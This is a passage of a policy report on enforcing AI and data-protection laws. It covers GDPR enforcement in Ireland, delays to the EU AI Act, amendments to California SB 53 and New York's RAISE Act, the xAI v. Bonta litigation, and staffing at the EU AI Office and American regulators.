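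Other legislators have borrowed only parts of Local Law 144. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to disclose their use of automated employment decision tools but does not require bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Privacy cases in Dublin

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Cross-border cases go to a lead regulator in the country where the company has its main European base. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland, so enforcement of the GDPR came to depend heavily on Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

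In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. This figure includes both recent and old cases, so it measures the backlog, not how long a case takes. In 2023 the group found that eight companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints to the Irish regulator.

Complaints that the privacy organization noyb filed on May 25, 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, show the effect of the lead-regulator rule. One, about Google's Android system, went to the French regulator. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so the French regulator could act alone, and it fined Google €50 million in less than eight months.

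The Irish regulator handled the complaints about Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, and the process took more than four and a half years. The regulator accepted Meta's main legal argument and proposed fines of at most €59 million in total. Other national regulators objected, and their joint board overruled the Irish regulator. The final fines, announced in January 2023, totalled €390 million. The French and Irish cases raised somewhat different legal questions, but much of the extra time was spent resolving the disagreement between regulators, a step the French case didn't require.

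By the end of 2025, the Irish regulator had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but had collected only about €20 million, or roughly 0.5%. Companies can appeal, and a court must confirm even an uncontested fine before the regulator can collect it. The largest fines were still in litigation.

Uncollected fines can still affect conduct. Meta changed the legal basis for its personalized advertising in Europe twice during 2023 while it was contesting the decisions against it. Privacy campaigners objected to the new arrangements too, but the company was clearly responding to the regulators. The total collected in fines leaves out this effect, and the total announced greatly overstates how complete enforcement was.

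The EU adopted a reform of GDPR enforcement procedure in November 2025. From April 2027, a lead regulator will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. That should shorten the years-long wait between a complaint and a decision. But the reform leaves Ireland in charge of the same companies and does not speed up court appeals. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by making the European Commission, rather than national regulators, responsible for general-purpose models.

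### American agencies and their own AI rules

Governments have also struggled to carry out AI rules that applied to themselves. In 2022, Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Together these contained 45 requirements for federal agencies, such as issuing guidance and planning for the staff they would need. They searched public records for evidence that each requirement had been carried out, and could confirm fewer than 40%.

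Lawrence and colleagues also checked whether agencies had published the required lists of their AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. They attributed the poor results largely to a lack of senior leadership and resources. No outside party could fine an agency that missed a deadline, and AI was a new task for offices that were already busy.

As with Local Law 144, missing evidence is ambiguous. An agency may have completed an internal task without announcing it, so the share of tasks completed was probably higher than the share the researchers could verify. The missing lists are harder to excuse, because agencies were required to publish them.

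Publication has improved greatly since then. In December 2022, Congress wrote the duty to list AI uses into law. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported AI uses, about 1,200 in all, but only five had supplied complete information on each use. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and set minimum safeguards for uses that could affect people's safety or rights. By the end of that year, the combined federal list had more than 1,700 entries, over twice as many as in 2023. The Trump administration replaced the budget office's instructions in April 2025 but kept the lists and the chief AI officers.

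After a weak start, agencies did better once they had a named official in charge, standard instructions and repeated outside checks. However, the list grew partly because AI use increased, and a longer list isn't evidence that anyone applied the safeguards.

### How close are these cases to the frontier AI laws?

In most of these cases, hardly anyone knew about a violation and also had the motive and the means to act on it. Turkish officials knew that half of the country's structures broke the rules, but with an election to win, they had little motive to enforce them. New York's job seekers had a reason to complain but couldn't see how employers used their scores. Chile's flat owners came closest to having all three, since they could see the cracks in their walls, stood to lose money and could sue the developer.

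Developers' safety staff are most likely to know about a violation of the frontier AI laws, but speaking up may put their careers at risk even with legal protection. The Attorney General can act but knows much less. The public would suffer most from a catastrophe but would usually discover the violation too late.

| Earlier law | Similar to frontier AI laws | Different from them |
|---|---|---|
| Building codes | They aim to prevent rare disasters, and hidden defects may not matter for years | There are vast numbers of builders, and engineers largely know what makes a building safe |
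| Environmental laws | The harm falls on people outside the company, while compliance costs the company money | Many businesses pollute, and officials can often measure pollution directly |
| Local Law 144 | Companies judge for themselves whether they are covered, and the public relies on what they post | It covers many employers, most of which rent their software from someone else |
| GDPR | Cases centre on a few very large companies, and fines depend on turnover | Violations are frequent and affect people who can complain |
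| US federal AI directives | The technology is new, expertise is scarce and many duties involve publishing documents | Government agencies regulate themselves and face no fines |

The GDPR is the closest match for the AI industry. The leading AI developers, which include Google, can afford to contest a decision for years, as Meta can. A regulator that oversees only a few companies won't have overloaded inspectors like those in the building-code study, but one badly handled case could take up much of its staff. Banking and aviation supervisors have far more experience overseeing a small number of powerful companies.

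Local Law 144 is the closest match for how the American laws are meant to work. It leaves employers discretion over whether they are covered, which should be less of a problem with frontier AI because so few companies can afford to train frontier models that outsiders can name most of those likely to be covered. But state officials face a similar uncertainty when a covered company files no incident reports, because they can't tell whether it had no incidents or failed to recognize them.

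## What can delay or weaken a law before it is enforced?

A regulator can enforce a duty only once it has taken effect and is specific enough to tell whether a company has broken it. Before then, technical standards may run late, legislators may reopen the law for changes, governments may promise not to issue fines for a period, and companies may challenge the law in court. Officials usually give reasons for a delay, some of them good. Together, AI laws in Europe, the United States and South Korea have faced all four problems since 2024.

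### Europe's missing standards

The biggest postponement so far concerns the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are standalone systems, such as software for hiring, policing or border control, and others are part of products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Providers must manage risks, keep logs and protect the systems against attack, among other duties, but the Act describes these duties too generally for an engineer to tell how much testing is enough.

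Harmonised standards were supposed to fill in the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, write them through a joint committee. The European Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume at first that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can also comply in its own way, but then it has to prove that it complies without knowing what a regulator will accept.

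The committee, formed in 2021, missed a deadline in autumn 2025 and set a new target of the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. The Commission's own guidance was also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that followed in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported.

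In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European firms, including ASML, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year "clock-stop" to delay the EU's AI Act, according to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. The same month, 52 organizations, experts and academics urged the European Commission to enforce the Act instead (EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025)). The Commission largely sided with the companies and proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

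Parliament approved the Omnibus on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on July 27, six days before the rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply. It delayed those rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rules for systems in regulated products by one year, to August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

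### Was the postponement justified?

The case for the delay is strong if the question is only whether companies could have complied with confidence in August 2026. At that time, the Official Journal listed no harmonised standard for the AI Act. The first, EN 18286, appeared there on October 14, about ten weeks after the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers only the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it one of the first building blocks of a wider set of standards that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

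Many governments were also late to name the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. The Omnibus's preamble argues that without standards, guidance and regulators, compliance would have cost far more than expected, and countries might have applied the rules differently. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that also opposed California's SB 53, said policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". A regulator that fined a company for guessing wrong about an unfinished standard would have struggled to defend the fine in court.

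The strongest argument against the delay is that it may never end for some products. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus postponed that cut-off along with the start date. It also clarified that a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. For example, a company that launches a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 can sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, the company would have had to comply before its first sale.

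The EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, raised this problem in January 2026. They had objected to the exemption for existing systems since 2021. The exemption's effect depends on what regulators count as a significant change. Most AI software changes often, so a strict reading would bring many products under the rules within a year or two. If regulators were lenient, providers would have a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, even when a redesign would make them safer.

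Postponing a law also affects companies' expectations. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, objects that reopening the EU AI Act undermines the work of businesses that had prepared for it. Competitors that waited saved money. Turkey's building amnesties had a similar but much more dangerous effect.

Once legislators reopen a law to change a date, they can change anything else in it. In the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall in a high-risk category but that the providers judge not to be high-risk. It estimated in its supporting documents that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year across the EU. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter from about 40 organizations, reports that Parliament and the governments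 both wanted to keep the registration, but with less information in the public database. The letter also complains that the Commission proposed the Omnibus without an impact assessment. The final text no longer requires companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, only to take measures that support such understanding. But legislators also used the Omnibus to strengthen the Act, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

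The EDPB and EDPS suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. That would have been better, since a company can tell people that it uses an AI system without waiting for a cybersecurity standard. Legislators instead delayed the high-risk requirements together, though they improved the proposal by fixing the start dates. The Commission had wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it decided that enough standards and guidance were ready, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Under the final law, the rules start on those two dates even if the standards are late again, unless legislators grant another delay.

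Even a fixed date doesn't guarantee enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, received their powers under the AI Act on August 2, 2026. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that, in practice, enforcement can begin only in countries that have set up their authorities.

### California's fixed definitions

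Before SB 53 passed, California legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General issue regulations changing which developers the law covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists this removal among 13 changes that narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

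An update therefore needs a new statute. If the department recommends a better definition on January 1, 2027, legislators will probably debate it until late summer and the governor will sign it in the autumn. Most California statutes take effect on the following January 1, so the new definition would apply from January 1, 2028. This fast timeline assumes that both houses agree and the governor doesn't veto the bill.

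A threshold based on training compute can become outdated within a year. The committee acknowledges in its analysis that training is becoming more efficient, so a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute. Suppose efficiency improves threefold in a year, and a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2027. A year later, another company could train an equally capable model with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶. If that company had trained no model above the threshold, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report or tell the state about an incident.

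The leading developers will stay covered because they keep training larger models. The gap in coverage matters more for newcomers and for smaller models that are unusually good at something dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53's stricter predecessor, in 2024 partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He wrote that "adaptability is critical", but SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no equivalent of the board that SB 1047 would have created to update its scope by regulation.

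The field moves quickly. The analysis includes OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 among its examples of modern frontier models, but both companies had replaced them with stronger models by the end of 2026.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the decision to legislators. Under the earlier version, the official who sues developers would also have decided which ones could be sued under the law. Voters can hold legislators responsible for extending a law to new companies, and companies can plan more easily when the law's scope is stable. Writing a regulation also takes time, because California agencies normally have to publish a draft and consider public comments first.

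One office can start and finish a regulation, while a statute needs approval from both houses and the governor, which gives lobbyists a chance to stop it at each stage. The people who got SB 53 narrowed could also try to block an update. The EU gives its regulator more discretion. According to the analysis, the Commission can consider a model's capabilities or number of users as well as compute, and a scientific panel can alert it to a risky model below the threshold. Instead of removing the Attorney General's power, California could have limited it, for example by allowing changes to the compute threshold but not to the penalties.

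Some of the other 12 changes will also affect enforcement. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, a developer whose frontier model weights are stolen would not have to report the theft as unauthorized access unless it led to death or injury, which would be too late for the report to serve as a warning.

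### Late starts and grace periods

Legislators often allow time between a law's passage and its first deadline so that a new regulator can hire staff and companies can build procedures they may never have had. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, which was feasible because the main developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Auditing requirements need more lead time because few firms could audit a frontier developer and there is little agreement on how they should do it.

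California plans a registry of independent verification organizations, outside bodies that the state recognizes to assess AI systems for safety. The registry was due in 2029, but Governor Newsom accelerated it with an executive order in September 2026. Because an executive order needs no vote, it can shorten a long lead time quickly, but it is also easy to reverse. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could withdraw the order or give the work a low priority.

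South Korea's AI Basic Act, a broad law with safety and transparency duties, took effect on January 22, 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies must still comply during that time, and officials can advise them and find out which rules cause confusion. This is useful when the rules are new and most mistakes are honest. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the grace period removes very little financial pressure on a large developer and matters more as a signal of how strict the government means to be.

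A grace period works best if companies believe it will end. A grace period of "at least a year" sets no date by which fines must begin, so a company that hopes for an extension may put off the expensive parts of compliance. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is likely to encourage companies elsewhere to hope for extensions.

Colorado delayed its AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. In May 2024 it became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect on February 1, 2026. They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they moved the date to June 30, 2026. In May 2026 they replaced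 the act with a narrower law, which starts in January 2027 and focuses on telling people about automated decisions.

Colorado's original act never took effect. A company that spent 2025 preparing for it probably wasted some money that it could have saved by doing nothing. The state's legislators may well have improved the law, and replacing a bad rule is better than enforcing it. But they passed the act before settling their main disagreements, and the delays gave opponents two more years to argue against it.

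### New York's second vote

New York also changed its law after passing it but before it took effect, using a procedure that is routine there. The governor can agree to sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it in their next session. These "chapter amendments" let the governor, who could otherwise veto the bill, negotiate changes after both houses have approved it.

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and would have taken effect 90 days after it was signed. Governor Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with legislative leaders, and the amendment followed in March 2026.

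| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | More than $100 million spent on training compute | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers must publish and follow a framework |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
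| Regulator | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office that can write rules |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The most important change is the loss of the release ban. The ban would have let the Attorney General argue that a model was too dangerous to release even if the developer had followed its own framework. Without it, New York depends much more on what developers promise, as California does. The ban would have been difficult to enforce, though, because the state would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable, perhaps before anything had gone wrong.

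The amendment also created the new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the first version lacked. A law with modest penalties and permanent staff to enforce them may achieve more than one with large penalties and no such staff. Whether New York made a good trade depends on how the office uses its power to write rules, and it has not yet started enforcing the act. Companies benefited immediately because much of the amended text matches California's, so they can prepare for both laws at once.

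### Washington against the states

A state law can also lose its force through preemption, which means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it that authority, but a president can't do so alone.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) dates the first attempt to May 2025, when a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In September the FCC asked whether state AI laws effectively prohibited telecommunications services. If they did,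 it could override them. In November, 36 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposal to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and Congress left the provision out.

President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state laws, and White House officials to draft a national statute for Congress.

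A week later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and 23 others wrote to the FCC that it had no authority over AI because Congress had not given it power to regulate information services. Their argument looks sound. The provision the FCC cited protects companies' ability to offer telecommunications, and a duty to publish a safety framework does not obviously prevent any company from doing that.

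The order has had limited results so far. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and in April it joined a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the act a month later. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but legislators were already trying to rewrite the act before the order. The order has not stopped the frontier safety laws. Within three weeks of it, Hochul had signed the RAISE Act and SB 53 had taken effect on schedule, and Illinois adopted its law in July 2026.

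The threat of federal preemption can weaken these laws even without a court ruling or a vote in Congress. A state deciding whether to hire ten specialists has to consider that Congress might make their work pointless, and a company deciding how much to spend on compliance can weigh the same risk. States use preemption too. SB 53 stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on frontier models, another change made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

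### xAI v. Bonta

Companies can also ask a court to block a law before the state enforces it against anyone. The most advanced case against a California AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover, among other things, the sources and owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain personal data or copyrighted work. Developers don't have to publish the data itself or their models' weights.

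xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its argument is that good training data is expensive to find, and that knowing which datasets a company uses is valuable only while competitors don't know. If the state forces the company to publish that information, xAI argues, it takes private property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. xAI also argued that the law is too vague (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026)) and that it violates the First Amendment. The speech argument rests on the principle that freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak.

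Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported. He accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had relied on generalities about the industry instead of showing what was distinctive about its own data. Bernal ruled only that xAI had failed to show it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. The company can still try to prove its claim with better evidence.

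OpenAI and Anthropic comply with AB 2013, according to Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit*. This weakens xAI's argument that compliance would ruin a developer but does not disprove it, because one company may have secrets that another lacks, and a very general summary reveals little to competitors or to the public. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on a particular drawing may find a dataset's name and collection dates, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

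xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California replied in July that the law serves an important governmental interest in giving the public information, Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents a brief on the state's side from a free-speech organization at Columbia University, adds that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about these systems. On this view, disclosure helps people make informed choices as consumers and citizens.

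At the hearing on November 18, 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by November 28, so Bernal's ruling stands and California can enforce the law. But AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the Attorney General would have to enforce it through the state's general law against unfair competition, and can choose not to.

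The appeal matters for SB 53 because that law also requires companies to publish information. Trade secrets should be a smaller problem there, since developers can redact them. The speech argument could be more serious. American courts are generally more willing to let a state make companies disclose plain facts about a product than express a contested opinion. The Ninth Circuit's recent climate ruling may indicate where the line between the two falls. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

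A list of training datasets resembles the emissions figures because both describe what a company has done. SB 53's transparency reports include summaries of how a developer assessed catastrophic risk, which look more like the reports on financial risk. So even if California successfully defends AB 2013, a similar challenge to SB 53 could still succeed.

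## Do regulators have the staff, money and skill?

A law that survives delays and lawsuits still needs a regulator that can carry it out. A regulator's administrative capacity is the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and procedures it has for its task. Regulators of frontier AI also need computing power, because some models are too large to test without specialized hardware.

If a developer tells a regulator that its new model can't help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the regulator needs enough staff to read the safety report, and those staff need the technical skill to judge whether the developer's tests would have revealed a real danger. A test can miss an ability because its questions were badly worded.

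The regulator may then want to run its own tests. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, officials need the developer's consent or a legal power to demand access. If the developer has published the weights, officials need computers that can run the model. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. At one byte per parameter, loading that model takes 2.8 terabytes of memory, so the regulator would have to rent or buy a cluster of AI chips.

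The budget has to cover those chips as well as salaries and lawyers. Regulators need procedures most when their results contradict the developer's. Officials then need to know who decides what happens next, how to protect the company's secrets and when to hear its side, or a court may overturn their decision. Staff also have to follow the procedures. New York City's staff didn't use their own workbook when they enforced the hiring-algorithm law.

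### The AI Office's headcount

The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team, which deals with the most advanced models, had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. About half of the office's staff work on other things, such as research and innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for the safety and compliance teams, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes a Commission vice-president who put the safety team at over 40, most of them with technical backgrounds. The office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so national regulators can't take over any of that work if the office doesn't get to it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

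The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In about September 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. Seven months after that deadline, it was still about 15 short of 160.

The AI Omnibus has since expanded the AI Office's responsibilities, making it the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people for its new central role and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision.

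By the following summer, the Commission was asking for 38 additional posts. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described these people as joining the office just as its enforcement powers began. But the Commission's own recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026), invites applications for about 40 contract jobs during 2027, which the Commission may postpone or cancel depending on the EU budget. The notice is the better evidence, so the office probably began enforcement without the extra staff.

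The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the current size of the two teams. Its reasoning is that the planned staff and budget look inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph agrees that the office is short of people and compares it with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger, had years of experience with competition cases, and opened its first formal proceedings, against X, within months of the rules taking effect.

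Other estimates are similar or higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance teams alone. The Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Dagens PS, puts the need at more than 150. All these estimates are judgements, because no regulator has supervised frontier models long enough to show how many people the job takes.

### A comparison with bank supervision

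Bank supervision is a rough benchmark for staffing. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises about 110 of the euro area's most important banking groups and has roughly 1,200 supervisory staff.

The companies the AI Office supervises most closely are harder to count. The Commission sent its first formal questions about model safety on August 29, 2026, but did not publish the recipients' names, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Soares names eight large developers that either signed at least part of the EU's code of practice or refused to. Adding a few Chinese companies brings the total to around a dozen, the number assumed here.

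| Regulator | Supervisory staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, July 2026 | 72 | about 12 | 6 |
| AI Office with 40 more posts | 112 | about 12 | 9 |
| AI Office at Pour Demain's target | 160 | about 12 | 13 |
| ECB banking supervision | about 1,200 | about 110 | 11 |

By this measure, the AI Office has a little over half as many people per company as the ECB, and Pour Demain's target would put the office slightly ahead. But the ECB's ratio leaves out the national supervisors who supply most members of its bank teams, and the AI Office's ratio counts the whole compliance team, which also deals with smaller providers. In August, for example, the office sent a second set of questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Counting only its safety team, the AI Office has about three people per leading developer.

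The work is also different. Banks report their capital and losses in standard forms, under rules that supervisors have refined for decades. The AI Office is still developing many of its methods. Its recruitment notice, for example, lists building new benchmarks among the tasks of its technical staff. Even with equal ratios, the AI Office would be in a weaker position than the ECB. But once it has a good test for hacking ability, it can run that test on every developer's models, so it doesn't need a dozen separate teams of specialists.

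### What the American regulators have

California's Office of Emergency Services is a large agency with a small AI task. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it 1,914 positions and $3 billion, including $2.2 billion in federal money, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. Those figures cover all its work, including disaster response. Developers submit their SB 53 reports through the web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which belongs to the agency's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The page does not give the number of people who read the reports.

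That number may not need to be large. Apart from incident reports, each large developer sends a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Ten developers would send about 40 summaries a year, which two or three people could easily read. They would have to recognize a weak risk assessment, though, and emergency managers don't normally have that skill. At least one person at the Office of Emergency Services probably does. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) at the University of Oxford before he moved to the agency. According to the report, early choices, including how to triage information about incidents, will shape California's approach for years.

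The California Attorney General's office has plenty of lawyers but needs engineers. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", but gives no headcount. These hires won't spend all their time on SB 53, because California has also passed laws on chatbots, training data and deepfakes.

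New York's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost of that supervision. The office can copy many of the department's procedures, but it will have to find its AI specialists outside the department.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers but has no power to enforce AI safety laws. State officials can use what CAISI publishes, but they can't order it to test a model they are worried about. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2024 fiscal year, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's equivalent, now called the AI Security Institute, started with £100 million, or about $135 million.

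### Pay, hiring rules and changing sides

In 2025 the AI Office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and its staff pay little tax on them. Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

Hiring rules make the shortage worse. The office can recruit only EU citizens, and it faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while waiting. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant about nine months later. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act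 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The recruitment notice for 2027 keeps most of these hurdles. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass the EU's standard selection tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six. The office wants people who can attack a model to find its weaknesses or protect its weights from theft. Many of them would have to give up a permanent, better-paid job for a contract that might end after a year.

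Governments can hire technical AI staff, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It pays more than the usual civil-service rates and accepts almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for the institute that year, so the office loses staff to another government as well as to companies. But the institute doesn't have to enforce a law, and many researchers would probably rather study new models than build legal cases.

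People also move between government, research and industry. One early member of the AI Office's safety team came from Google. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Neither moved directly from a regulator, but their moves show that government and industry recruit from the same small pool.

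A regulator gains a lot from hiring someone who has worked for a developer and knows which test results the company would have on file. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to antagonize it, and one who takes such a job can tell the new employer which violations the regulator is likely to miss. A list of job changes can't show how often either happens.

The EU requires former staff to report new jobs for two years after they leave, and it can forbid jobs that conflict with its interests. A complete ban on joining AI developers would protect the office better but would put off the many candidates who expect to return to industry. The six-year limit is also a problem, because contract employees who reach it will have to look for another job, and developers are among the most likely employers.

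### Ways to add capacity

Charging the industry is the most direct way to pay for more staff. The ECB funds its banking supervision with fees from banks. The European Banking Authority (2025), which helps write the EU's banking rules, had 29 temporary posts funded by fees in 2025, 20 of them for the EU's law on crypto-assets. New York and Illinois will charge large AI developers in a similar way.

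Critics of such fees worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it, especially when there are only a few. The objection is weaker if the law makes the fee compulsory and sets it by a formula, because a company then can't punish the regulator by paying less, though it can still sue. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees Meta and TikTok owed under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. Fees also don't change rigid pay scales, so even with more money the AI Office could advertise more posts and still fail to fill the technical ones.

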